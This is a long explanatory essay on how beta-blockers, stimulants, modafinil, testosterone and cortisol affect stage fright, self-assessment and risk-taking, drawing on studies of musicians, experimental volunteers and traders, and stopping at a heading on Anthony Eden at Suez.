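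The rise from 27% to 70% probably exaggerates the change. The first survey was answered by 55% of the players, but the second by only about 11%, if the orchestras were still about the same size in 2015. The second survey also grew out of research for a documentary about performance anxiety, a subject likely to attract people who suffer from it. For nearly every other remedy, the share of players who had tried it also rose steeply, from 17% to 74% for physical exercise and from 4% to 37% for massage. This means either that musicians in general had begun to try many more remedies or that the second survey attracted those who had.

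Other recent surveys also find that use is common, though they too depend on volunteers. *Perceptions and Prevalence of Anxiolytic Medication Usage for Performance Enhancement Among Musicians* (Kuwabara, Miller Olson and Stanek, 2024) surveyed 311 American musicians and found that 57% took beta-blockers for job auditions and 51% for performances. *Navigating the Orchestral World* (Bergen, Connor and McDermott, 2025) found that more than half of the classical musicians it surveyed in Australia had used them.

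### Nerves or rivals?

In the 2015 survey, 36% of those who had tried beta-blockers would consider taking one for an orchestral concert, 74% for a solo and 90% for an audition. An audition is competitive, but it is also more frightening than a concert because the player is alone and every mistake is audible. A solo is similarly exposed but usually has no job at stake, so the large rise from concerts to solos suggests that exposure matters more than rivalry. Kuwabara and colleagues found a different pattern, with only 19% taking beta-blockers for solos, perhaps because many orchestral players rarely perform solos.

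Nerves and rivalry are hard to separate, because much of the fear at an audition is fear of losing the job to someone else. But Saltzstein's interviews suggest that some players take beta-blockers because of their rivals. Most of the 15 interviewees assumed they would be competing against people who were "on something", and one thought this was almost universal at auditions. Several said that when they were younger, they had believed they would be at a disadvantage without the drug. A conservatory professor reported that students often asked about it because they didn't want to be the only nervous person at an audition.

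Most of the interviewees who had taken beta-blockers did not enjoy playing on them. Some felt flat or missed the adrenaline, and a few had stopped. Musicians who take beta-blockers anyway because their competitors do are in an enhancement race. An audition meets all five conditions for the drugs to spread: they are cheap and easy to get, they help nervous players, only one person wins the post, candidates suspect one another of taking them, and nobody tests for them. But Saltzstein chose woodwind players because they face especially fierce competition, so the pressure may be weaker among violinists, whom orchestras hire in larger numbers.

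The pressure to take beta-blockers also has a limit. Players who are already calm gain little from the drugs and may play worse on them, so they have no good reason to copy rivals who take them. The pressure falls on moderately nervous players, who can no longer expect their competitors to be shaking too.

### Is calming nerves cheating?

WADA bans beta-blockers only in certain sports. According to the South African Institute for Drug-Free Sport's *Nadolol*, the 2026 rules forbid them at all times in archery, shooting and some underwater sports, and only during competition in golf, darts, billiards and motor racing. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* explains that the ban applies where the drugs may improve control or steadiness. In 2025 WADA lifted the ban for ski jumping and several freestyle and snowboard events, based on information from the sport's federation.

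No such rule seems to exist in music. Fewer than 10% of the musicians surveyed by Kuwabara and colleagues thought taking beta-blockers was unethical, though 32% considered them performance-enhancing. Saltzstein's interviewees compared the drug to an asthma inhaler or a strap that supports a clarinet. They argued that it lets musicians play as well as they do in the practice room but doesn't teach anyone to play. Adrian Bradbury, a cellist who has studied stage fright, told the string players' magazine The Strad that he would never judge musicians by how they dealt with it, only by how well they played.

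Audiences may also benefit when musicians take beta-blockers. A gifted but nervous oboist who takes them could make the orchestra better, whereas an archer who takes them to steady a hand only changes who wins. Auditions without beta-blockers aren't neutral either, since they favour people who happen to stay calm.

Opponents reply that playing under pressure is part of the job. A player who needs a beta-blocker to win a post may need one to keep it, and may never learn to cope without it. An orchestra that hires someone who takes the drug only for auditions may also find that the player performs difficult solos worse in concert than at the audition.

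The comparison with an inhaler is also weak. Most performers feel some nerves, and psychiatrists don't class ordinary nervousness as an illness, though some stage fright is severe enough for a diagnosis of social anxiety disorder. In *The occurrence of performance anxiety among musicians* (1990), a survey of a university music school, only 16.5% of 302 respondents said anxiety impaired their playing. Dianna Kenny, a psychologist who developed a scale to measure stage fright, advises against regular use of beta-blockers even in severe cases and recommends cognitive behavioural therapy, which has longer-lasting effects.

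The most serious objection is that beta-blocker use puts pressure on musicians who would rather abstain. In 1992 Jacquelyn Slomka warned in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report* that one musician's use of the drugs could compel another to take them, much as doping does among athletes. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, has proposed that governments test enhancements for safety and make them openly available. Saltzstein replies that this would reassure musicians about side effects but not reduce the pressure, because candidates would still assume that everyone else had taken the drug.

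Widespread use may also change what counts as good playing. Some interviewees feared that reliable, technically perfect performances, which recordings also encourage, had made listeners less tolerant of the mistakes that come with artistic risk. The Eastman School of Music's *Looking for Perfection in an Imperfect Process* similarly argues that audition committees often rank clean execution above musical intent and quality of sound.

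The musicians are not quite as relaxed about the drug as they claim. One regular user was quick to tell Saltzstein about winning a national audition before ever taking it. Another player said that nobody wants to feel they won a job because of a beta-blocker, but added that there was no way to make it illegal because music is "not really a sport". Golf and music may treat beta-blockers differently partly because golf has someone to enforce a ban.

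### Fear that gets in the way and doubt that may be right

Removing a violinist's tremor does little harm, because the tremor contains no useful information about how to play the next phrase. Doubt, however, may be a response to a real problem with a decision. A commander who hesitates over an order may have noticed that the intelligence is thin or that the target is close to a school. So evidence that people play better without a tremor does not show that they would make better decisions without doubt.

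Beta-blockers can help some people think, at least in exams. *The effect of beta blockade on stress-induced cognitive dysfunction in adolescents* (1991) reports on 32 students with severe exam nerves who took propranolol before retaking the SAT, an American university admissions test. Their average score rose by 130 points, but all of them took the drug, so practice and the expectation of doing better may explain some of the gain. *The effect of acute beta-adrenoceptor blockade on examination performance* (Drew, Barnes and Evans, 1985) compared propranolol with a placebo in 35 medical students. According to Bourgeois, the students did better at arithmetic and verbal reasoning on the drug, especially those who were anxious, though nearly half of those who took it had side effects such as nausea or headaches.

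These tests have correct answers, and the fear of failing doesn't indicate what they are. The tests don't involve choosing whether to accept a danger or harm someone else. The drug also didn't need to change what the students wanted. The musicians who took atenolol were just as frightened beforehand, and a commander who took it might have a slower pulse but the same misgivings.

Surgery comes closer to such decisions. In a study that Bourgeois describes, surgeons' heart rates averaged 121 beats a minute while they operated, and 40 mg of oxprenolol lowered this to 84. But a slower pulse doesn't show that they made better choices about when to cut or stop.

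Looking calm can still be an advantage. Saltzstein notes that some applicants for highly paid jobs now take beta-blockers before interviews. If interviewers mistake calm for competence, the drug could help someone win a position of power without making them better at the decisions it requires.

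## What stimulants and modafinil do to confidence and risk-taking

Beta-blockers mostly calm the body, but amphetamine, methylphenidate and modafinil act on the brain, including the parts that deal with effort and reward, so they are more likely to change a person's decisions. In laboratory tests, a single dose of methylphenidate has made some healthy adults more willing to gamble, and modafinil has made some sleep-deprived people overestimate their performance. Other tests found no change or the opposite, so none of the three drugs reliably makes people bolder.

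### How the drugs act

A nerve cell that releases dopamine or noradrenaline normally takes most of it back through proteins called transporters. Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline one, so more of both chemicals stays active between cells. Amphetamine does the same and also makes cells release extra dopamine. Modafinil also blocks the dopamine transporter, but it affects several other brain chemicals, and researchers only partly understand how it keeps people awake.

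In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) found little sign that stimulants sharpen attention directly, as many people assume they do. The researchers compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a prescribed stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The biggest differences were in networks that reflect wakefulness and the expectation of reward, while the attention networks did not differ detectably. Five healthy adults showed similar changes after taking 40 mg of methylphenidate. Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull tasks seem more worth doing, so people persist with them.

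That could also affect how people judge themselves, since someone who finds a task more rewarding may conclude that they are doing it well. Müller, Rowe and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, gave 64 rested adults either 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The modafinil group did better on the hardest planning and memory problems. They also enjoyed nearly all the tasks much more, although their general mood was no better than the placebo group's. Because they even enjoyed a task more when the drug made no difference to their scores on it, their enjoyment was a poor guide to where the drug was helping.

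Not everyone becomes more motivated. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of the avoidance of cognitive control*, a study of 100 healthy adults, methylphenidate made the more impulsive participants more eager to avoid a demanding rule-switching task, even though they performed it faster.

### More effort, less method

Most tests of these drugs use short, simple tasks. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) instead used knapsack problems, in which a person must choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are a clock that weighs 6 kg and is worth £90, and two vases that each weigh 5 kg and are worth £70. The clock has the highest value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for a vase, so the best choice is the two vases. The study's problems had 10 or 12 items, which gives 1,024 or 4,096 combinations. Nobody can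 try them all in a few minutes, so people need a systematic approach.

Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per session, in an order that varied. Neither they nor the researchers knew which capsule was which. In each session they attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt.

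Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not detectably change that. But the knapsacks they chose were slightly less valuable on average when they had taken a drug, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they took about 50% longer over each problem, according to Good Morning America. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with placebo, and they moved more items in and out of the knapsack. On modafinil, the increases in time and moves were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

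The average gain in value per move, which Bowman and colleagues called productivity, also fell on all three drugs. The first full knapsack people put together shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests they were searching more randomly.

The people who were most productive on placebo tended to lose the most productivity on the drugs. The last column of the table shows the correlation between participants' productivity relative to one another on each drug and on placebo. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept their relative positions, and −1 would mean that the drug exactly reversed them.

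| Drug | Extra moves per attempt | Correlation with productivity on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate, 30 mg | 6.1 | −0.43 |
| Dextroamphetamine, 15 mg | 7.2 | −0.21 |
| Modafinil, 200 mg | 1.9 (could be chance) | −0.55 |

Good Morning America reported that people in the top quarter on placebo often ended up in the bottom quarter on methylphenidate. Luck alone would not explain these reversals, because people who happened to do well on the placebo day would tend to fall back towards the average on another day, but not below it. Some below-average performers improved on methylphenidate, apparently because they put in more time.

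Still, the experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues had not predicted the reversal. It is also hard to explain why people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs work in similar ways. Scores on simpler tests of memory, planning and reaction time did not predict who would gain or lose, so a user could not easily find out beforehand.

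If the finding holds up, a strong problem-solver has little reason to copy a rival who takes one of these drugs. But the rival might look impressive, because longer hours and more activity are easier to see than a decline in the quality of each step.

### Overconfidence and lack of sleep

Bowman and colleagues studied how well people worked, but other researchers have studied whether people on these drugs know how well they are working. One way to measure overconfidence is to compare how sure people are with how often they are right. Someone who averages 80% confidence in their answers but gets only 65% right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

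Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake and working for 64 hours and tested them on visual judgement and mental arithmetic. Those on placebo got worse as they tired, but they still judged their own performance well. Those who took 20 mg of dextroamphetamine also judged theirs well. Those who took 300 mg of modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after the dose, roughly when the drug peaks in the blood. The trial tested only one dose of each drug, so it does not show whether dextroamphetamine leaves self-assessment intact at higher doses.

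The effect was weaker in volunteers who had slept normally. A follow-up study, *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues, 2004), found only a trend towards mild overconfidence among them.

Two later studies again tested sleep-deprived people. In one, *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), 16 adults stayed up on two nights and took 300 mg of modafinil on one and a placebo on the other. Two hours after each dose, they drove in a simulator. Modafinil helped them keep to their lane, but it had less effect on their speed control, their reaction times and how often they left the road. They also rated their driving more highly on modafinil, possibly too highly on short trips.

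*Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 11 Belgian military student pilots who stayed awake for 24 hours on two occasions. On one they took 200 mg of modafinil at 8 pm and again at 4 am, and on the other they took a placebo that the researchers described as slow-release caffeine. They did a ten-minute test ten times on each occasion, pressing a key as soon as a signal appeared. They predicted their performance before each test and rated it afterwards.

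At 4 am, the pilots took 333 milliseconds to respond on average with modafinil, compared with 383 on placebo, and had about 3 lapses per test instead of 12. On placebo, they tended to rate themselves higher when they had been faster (a moderate correlation), but on modafinil their ratings had no detectable relation to their speed.

Van Cutsem and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but they also point to a simpler explanation. Average reaction times ranged from 326 to 383 milliseconds over the placebo trial but only from 318 to 338 over the modafinil trial, so the pilots had less change to notice on modafinil. The missing correlation also doesn't show that the pilots overrated themselves, because inaccurate ratings can be too low as well as too high. All 11 pilots could tell which trial used modafinil, so their ratings may partly reflect their expectations of the drug.

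When asked whether they felt safe to fly, the pilots said no 7% of the time on modafinil and 15% on placebo, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Any added confidence may have been justified, since they were more alert on modafinil, but nobody tested their flying. Van Cutsem and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which modafinil did not change confidence.

There is some evidence that modafinil makes sleep-deprived people overconfident, but very little that it does so in people who have slept. Taking the drug may still be the better option for someone who can't rest, because an exhausted person can perform terribly even while judging their performance accurately. Overconfidence is most dangerous when a rested colleague could take over, because a person who feels fine is less likely to hand over the work.

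### Gambling with a certain sum

People can also take bigger risks without misjudging their own ability. Gross, Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Helping is Risky*, gave 154 healthy adults 30 mg of methylphenidate, 60 mg of atomoxetine or a placebo. Participants then chose repeatedly between a guaranteed £5.40 and a gamble that paid £9.36 or nothing, with the chance of winning varying from 0 to 100%. Someone who cared only about the average return would gamble whenever that chance was above about 58% (5.40 divided by 9.36).

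Gross and colleagues classed 90% of participants on placebo as risk averse, compared with 78% on methylphenidate. Those on methylphenidate accepted a lower chance of winning, by about five percentage points on average. Someone who would otherwise have required a 70% chance would have accepted about 65%.

Atomoxetine treats attention deficit disorder but, unlike methylphenidate, does not raise dopamine in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward. It had no detectable effect on risk-taking, which fits the idea that dopamine there makes people bolder. But the trial also found no detectable difference between the atomoxetine and methylphenidate groups, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

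Participants also decided whether to give up money to help a stranger. Methylphenidate did not change how generous they were when the outcome was certain. When helping was a gamble, they helped more often because the drug had weakened one part of restraint, risk aversion. It did not detectably reduce their concern for the stranger.

### Chasing losses

Campbell-Meiklejohn, Simonsen and colleagues (*In for a penny, in for a pound*, 2012) gave 20 healthy adults 20 mg of methylphenidate and another 20 a placebo. Participants began each of 30 rounds with a loss and could either accept it or go double or nothing. A loss of 10 would become 20 after one failed gamble, 40 after two and 80 after three. The odds of recovering the money were low, and participants did not know them exactly.

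People on placebo gambled less when the stakes were higher and as their losses mounted over the session. Those on methylphenidate gambled at about the same rate regardless of the stakes. Science News' *Gamblers go all-in on Ritalin* notes that the participants were women, so the result may not apply equally to men.

Whether this kind of boldness helps depends on the odds. In the lottery that Gross and colleagues used, a gamble with a 65% chance of winning was worth £6.08 on average, more than the certain £5.40, so many cautious participants would have earned more by taking more risks. In the double-or-nothing game, continuing to gamble usually increased the loss. A drug that makes high stakes less of a deterrent could therefore help someone who is too cautious to take good bets, but it could ruin someone who can't stop taking bad ones.

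Neither experiment directly measured loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The lottery involved no losses, and the second game offered only ways to deal with a loss that had already happened.

### Null and opposite results

Results from other tests of methylphenidate are less consistent. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks and must learn that the decks with the biggest wins also have the worst losses. *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) stimulant medications as cognitive enhancers*, a review, describes an experiment in which the drug made no difference on the standard version but led healthy adults to make more risky choices on a modified one.

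In *Waiting Impulsivity*, 28 healthy volunteers more often responded too early when a cue signalled a reward after they had taken 20 mg of methylphenidate. The drug's effect on how much evidence they gathered before deciding depended on how impulsive they already were.

Methylphenidate can make children with attention deficit disorder gamble more cautiously. *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Decision Making in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* used the Cambridge Gamble Task, in which players guess whether a token is under a red or a blue box and then bet some of their points on the guess. The children bet about 70% of their points when taking a placebo and 61% when taking methylphenidate, but the drug did not make them better at adjusting their bets to the odds.

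There is less evidence that modafinil affects risk-taking, and it is mixed. In *Cognitive enhancing effects of modafinil in healthy volunteers*, 60 young men took 100 mg of modafinil, 200 mg or a placebo. Modafinil improved their planning, their memory for numbers and patterns, and their ability to stop an action they had already begun. It did not change how they bet in the Cambridge Gamble Task, though they took longer to decide.

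In a trial of 20 people with a gambling disorder, 200 mg of modafinil reduced the average bet on a slot machine by about 10%, according to *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of gambling disorder*. The impulsive gamblers made less risky decisions on the drug, but the less impulsive ones made riskier decisions. If healthy people responded the same way, modafinil would embolden those who are normally careful, but a trial of 20 problem gamblers can't show whether they do.

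Animal experiments are also inconclusive. *SK609, a novel dopamine D3 receptor agonist and norepinephrine transporter blocker* reports that a high dose of methylphenidate increased rats' risky choices when the odds were poor. *Effects of 5-HT2C, 5-HT1A receptor challenges and modafinil* found that a lower dose of modafinil reduced gambling and loss-chasing in mice, but twice that dose reduced neither.

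Pooling many trials would help, but researchers have mostly done this to study cognition rather than confidence or risk-taking. *The efficacy of modafinil as a cognitive enhancer* (2019), for example, combined 19 placebo-controlled trials of the drug's cognitive effects in rested adults. On current evidence, a single dose of methylphenidate probably makes healthy adults slightly more willing to gamble on average, though the effect varies with the person and the task. The evidence that modafinil does the same is weak.

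### Regular use

In all the experiments on people described so far, except the brain scans of children, participants took a drug once or a few times. Someone who takes a stimulant every working day might adapt to it, or its effects might build up. In a 2022 review cited by Van Cutsem and colleagues, Van Puyvelde and others called for research into modafinil and overconfidence in both regular and occasional users. They argued that armed forces should ban modafinil as a smart drug, except to deal with an occasional loss of sleep.

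Even occasional use can have delayed effects. At noon and 4 pm on the day after their sleepless night, the Belgian pilots felt sleepier if they had taken modafinil than if they had taken the placebo. Someone in a long crisis might be tempted to take another dose then.

Comparisons of stimulant users with non-users are suggestive but can't show whether the drug caused the difference. *Reduced Sensitivity to Negative Feedback May Lead to Risky Decision‐Making* (Liu, Chen and Muggleton, 2025) used a game in which each pump of a balloon earns money but a burst loses it. People who used amphetamine had weaker brain responses to bad outcomes than people who did not. *Attenuated Neural Processing of Risk in Young Adults* (Reske, Stewart and colleagues, 2015) made a similar comparison between 158 occasional stimulant users and 50 non-users. Amphetamine may dull people's response to losses, but people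 who care less about losses may also be more willing to try amphetamine. These users also chose how to take the drug, often in unknown doses, so their results are a poor guide to the effects of a prescribed tablet.

### What users can notice

Kay and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which strong performers did no better, and sometimes worse, on stimulants but thought they had improved. Such people would probably keep taking the drug and recommend it to others.

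People can also become bolder without feeling any different. In the trial by Gross and colleagues, 38% of participants correctly guessed which of the three capsules they had taken, about the rate expected by chance. Methylphenidate still increased risk-taking among those who guessed wrong.

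## Testosterone, cortisol and risk appetite in finance and business

Testosterone has a reputation for making people bolder. Doctors prescribe it to men whose bodies make too little, but a healthy trader or executive might take it hoping to outdo more timid rivals. A small 2008 study of London traders seemed to support that hope, but a 2025 trial of 1,000 men found that a single dose had no detectable effect on their willingness to take risks or compete.

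### Seventeen traders

For *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor* (2008), John Coates, a former trader, and the neuroscientist Joe Herbert followed 17 male traders in the City of London for eight working days. The traders gave saliva samples at 11 am and 4 pm and recorded their profits and losses. Their testosterone was higher on days when they made more than their daily average for the month, and the morning level predicted the day's profit.

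The two researchers suspected that a feedback loop known as the winner effect was at work, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles*. A male athlete's testosterone rises before a contest, then rises further if he wins and falls if he loses. The increase may make a winner more confident and more willing to take risks, which could help him win again and raise his testosterone further. But taking more risks helps a trader only while his bets are good on average, and a trader in this loop eventually makes bets that lose money. If many traders did this at once, they could inflate a market bubble.

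The study couldn't show that testosterone caused the profits. Some traders may have made money before 11 am, which could have raised their testosterone, or a good night's sleep may have raised both testosterone and profits. The eight days also fell in an unusually calm period for the markets, as National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* points out.

### Cortisol and caution

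Coates and Herbert found that the traders' cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, rose when the market or their own results became more volatile. They suggested that a long crisis could keep cortisol high and make traders too cautious, which would deepen a crash.

In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues tested how raised cortisol affects financial risk-taking in 36 volunteers. Tablets of hydrocortisone, the medicinal form of cortisol, raised the volunteers' levels by 69% over eight days, about as much as the researchers had previously seen in traders during a volatile spell. The volunteers chose between lotteries with real prizes, both on hydrocortisone and on a placebo, while a comparison group took only the placebo.

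The researchers modelled the subjective value of £x as x to the power r, where a lower r means more risk aversion. On placebo, r was 0.50, so a coin toss for £100 or nothing was worth the same as a certain £25. After eight days of raised cortisol, r was 0.35 and the same coin toss was worth £14.

The first dose alone made no detectable difference, although it more than tripled cortisol levels. But in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) gave 34 young men a single large dose, and the men invested about 70% more in volatile stocks than they did on placebo. Cortisol may make people bolder for an hour and more cautious after a week, but both experiments were small.

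If a sustained rise in cortisol makes people cautious, a leader in a long crisis might want a drug to lower it. Neither experiment tested such a drug. Lowering cortisol could be dangerous, because very low levels are life-threatening (Herbert 2018, *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*).

### Bubbles in the laboratory

Cueva and colleagues also gave 41 young men testosterone gel three times over 48 hours. On testosterone, the men put 46% more money into volatile stocks than on placebo, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This seemed to be because they had become more optimistic about future prices, not because they minded risk less. In a separate laboratory market where 142 people traded without taking any hormone, natural testosterone levels did not predict profits, although they had among the London traders.

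In *The Bull of Wall Street* (2017), Nadler, Jiao and colleagues studied whole markets. They recruited 140 men with an average age of 23 and ran 17 trading sessions. In ten sessions every trader had used testosterone gel the evening before, and in the other seven every trader had used a placebo gel.

The men traded shares that paid either nothing or 18 cents, with equal probability, after each of 12 periods. The average payment was 9 cents, so a share was worth an average of $1.08 at the start and 9 cents before the last payment. The traders had a table of these values, so the main reason to pay more was the hope of selling to someone who would pay even more. In the first round, bids averaged 78 cents in the testosterone sessions and 53 cents in the placebo sessions, while the average value of a share over the round was about 59 cents. Over all three rounds, bubbles, measured by how far prices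 rose above a share's true value, were 114% larger under testosterone.

Because everyone in a session used the same gel, the experiment compared only ten markets with seven, and a few excitable traders could have pushed up prices for a whole group. It also doesn't show whether a man on testosterone would beat rivals who weren't taking it, which is what matters most in an enhancement race. The bubbles didn't make the testosterone groups richer, since any gain from selling an overpriced share came from the trader who bought it.

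### A trial of 1,000 men

*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. Between 2018 and 2023, 1,000 Canadian men aged 18 to 45 put a gel in their noses that contained either 11 mg of testosterone or none. Half an hour later they began a series of tasks for real money. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their predictions and methods of analysis before looking at the data.

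Before the team became sceptical, three of its members had suggested in a review that testosterone adjusts risk-taking in useful ways (Apicella, Carre and Dreber, 2014).

The table shows the nine main outcomes. All the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Predicted effect of testosterone | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to a player who can reject it, out of $10 | Higher | $0.06 higher |
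| Unfair offers rejected | More | 1.5 percentage points more |
| Money entrusted to another player, out of $10 | Less | $0.08 more |
| Share of entrusted money returned | More | 0.4 points more |
| Gift to another player, out of $10 | Smaller | $0.04 smaller |
| Chose to compete for pay | More often | 1.9 points more often |
| Risk aversion | Lower | 0.08 standard deviations lower |
| Loss aversion | Lower | 0.03 standard deviations higher |
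| Sensitivity of charitable gifts to their cost | Lower | Slightly higher |

The trial was large enough to rule out all but small effects. It gave strong evidence against any reduction in risk aversion of more than about 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a man of average boldness to about the 60th percentile. By comparison, eight days of raised cortisol had shifted risk aversion by about one standard deviation. The trial also gave strong evidence against any increase in competing of more than about ten percentage points.

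A weak dose probably doesn't explain why the trial found no effect. In earlier research the nasal gel raised testosterone in the blood by 60–80%, and the skin gel that Nadler and colleagues used raised it by 63%. Timing might explain the different results, because Nadler's participants traded the day after using the gel.

Dreber and colleagues suspect that many of the earlier findings were false positives. Hormone experiments are expensive, so researchers tend to recruit few people and measure many things. If a hormone has no effect, a team that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one result that is significant at the usual 5% level.

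### Confidence, honesty and empathy

In a test on 1,000 men, testosterone made no detectable difference to how well they answered questions with an obvious but wrong answer, Knight, Nave and colleagues (2026) reported in *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?*. On average, the men answered 3.01 of seven questions correctly on testosterone and 2.86 on placebo, according to Dolan (2026), in *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn’t make men overconfident*. An earlier experiment on 243 men, *Single-Dose Testosterone Administration Impairs Cognitive Reflection in Men* (2017), had found that those who took testosterone did worse on such questions. Some of the researchers behind that experiment designed the larger test with colleagues who had got different results.

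The researchers had expected testosterone to make the men more confident, but those who took it estimated their own scores about a third of a question lower. Gideon Nave, one of the researchers, told Dolan that other teams should replicate this result before anyone relies on it. Both groups overrated themselves compared with the average participant by similar amounts.

There is little sign that a single dose of testosterone makes men less scrupulous, either. In *Testing the influence of testosterone administration on men's honesty*, Henderson, Thoelen and colleagues (2018) paid 242 men according to the die roll they reported, which only they could see. Men lied for money with or without testosterone, and it made no significant difference. Another experiment, *Testosterone administration does not alter the brain activity*, found no change in the brain responses involved in empathy. However,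 Dreber and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the same nasal gel affected aggression and dehumanisation in men, so testosterone may weaken some kinds of restraint.

### All the studies together

Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*, combined 52 studies totalling 17,340 participants. They found almost no correlation (−0.002) between testosterone and risk-taking, and no detectable difference between men and women. Their search ended in March 2023, so the analysis does not include the trial of 1,000 men.

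This analysis contains less evidence about taking testosterone than its size suggests, because only seven of its 94 measurements came from giving people the hormone. Another 51 compared finger lengths, and repeating the analysis without them gave essentially the same result.

Lottery tasks were an exception, with a correlation of 0.09. Even if that correlation is real, testosterone would account for less than 1% of the variation between people in those tasks. The exception may well be due to chance, because an overall test found no significant difference between types of risk task.

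### Months of treatment and real markets

A man who takes testosterone to get ahead at work would probably take it for months, and there is much less evidence about that. *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood* (Lieberman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) reports a US Army trial in which 50 young men received four weekly injections of testosterone or a placebo while they exercised hard and ate far too little. The hormone had no consistent effect on risk-taking, aggression or competition. But the researchers had chosen the dose to keep testosterone near normal when undereating would have lowered it, so the trial is weak evidence about men who raise theirs well above normal.

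Dreber and colleagues mention a trial in which 200 menopausal women took testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. The hormones had no effect on a range of economic choices. High doses may have different effects. Lieberman and colleagues describe an experiment in which men who took 240 mg of a synthetic testosterone a day became slightly more irritable and hostile within three days.

*No Evidence for a Relationship Between Hair Testosterone Concentrations and 2D:4D Ratio* used hair samples that reflected about three months of natural testosterone levels and found no link with risk-taking, though few of the participants were men.

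Laboratory tasks also differ from real finance. Herbert contrasts an ordinary person making small choices with a professional who trades millions of pounds a day and could lose his job. He considers it legally, practically and ethically impossible to test the effects of hormones by giving them to working traders.

People in a lottery task are usually told the odds, whereas traders have to guess where prices will go. If testosterone works by making people optimistic about prices, as Cueva and colleagues thought, a lottery with known odds would not show the effect. The large trial is therefore evidence against the idea that a dose of testosterone makes men like risk more, but it does not refute the market experiments. Those experiments need repeating with many more groups, ideally with treated and untreated traders in the same market.

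The effect may also depend on the situation. In *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration*, young men on testosterone took more risks when the choice was framed positively and fewer when it was framed negatively. PsyPost's *Testosterone enhances men’s sensitivity to the negative outcomes of risky choices* describes an experiment with either lives or cash at stake. Testosterone did not change how often men took risks overall, but it made them more likely to choose the safe option just after a gamble went badly, which someone taking it to suppress doubt would probably not want.

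### Fingers and faces

Few executives would give researchers a blood sample, but photographs of them are easy to find, so some researchers have used the width of a man's face relative to its height as a sign of his testosterone. In 2011 Elaine Wong and colleagues reported that large American companies tended to do better financially when their male chief executives had wider faces. But when Brian Bird and colleagues compared men's faces with their measured testosterone in 2016, they found no reliable link. A wide face might affect how people treat an executive, but it can't substitute for a testosterone measurement. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on faces.

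A longer ring finger relative to the index finger is supposed to indicate more exposure to testosterone before birth. Earlier research had found that traders with relatively long ring fingers earned more and lasted longer in the job. Brañas-Garza and Rustichini (2011), in *Organizing Effects of Testosterone and Economic Behavior*, doubted that a taste for risk could fully explain why these traders lasted, and proposed that reasoning ability might also matter.

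The link between finger length and risk-taking is doubtful. In *The digit ratio (2D:4D) and economic preferences*, Dreber and colleagues counted 109 earlier tests, of which 15 found a significant link in the expected direction, one found the opposite and 93 found nothing significant. Chance alone would normally produce fewer than 15, but researchers may have been more likely to publish positive results. The study's own sample of 330 women showed no robust link. The paper also cites research that measured testosterone in umbilical cord blood and found that neither the hormone nor finger length predicted economic preferences later in life.

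Testosterone before birth might shape the developing brain in ways that a later dose cannot reproduce, so even a perfect measure of prenatal exposure would not show how taking testosterone would affect a 45-year-old executive.

### Who takes it?

Nadler and colleagues state that some financial professionals take testosterone to improve their performance, but nobody seems to have surveyed how many. Anecdotes about bankers or company heads who visit testosterone clinics rarely make clear whether the man had a medical need. Testosterone tends to decline with age, so a prescription may be ordinary treatment. A man with a deficiency may also feel better on testosterone and work harder, but a healthy rival would learn little from that about what the drug could do for him.

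Users may find it hard to judge a single dose. In the experiment by Nadler and colleagues, among traders who guessed which treatment they had received, 70% of the testosterone group and 73% of the placebo group believed they had received the hormone. A trader who has a good week after using the gel could easily credit it, and colleagues who believe him would have a reason to try it too.

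## Drug use by heads of government in international crises

Historians have medical records for a few heads of government. Anthony Eden had a prescription for an amphetamine when he sent British troops to Suez. John F. Kennedy had an amphetamine injection shortly before he met the Soviet leader in Vienna. Adolf Hitler's doctor gave him injections for about nine years. All three men were ill or in pain, and there is no evidence that any of them took a drug because he thought an opponent might be taking one. It is much harder to tell whether the drugs changed their decisions.

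### Eden at Suez

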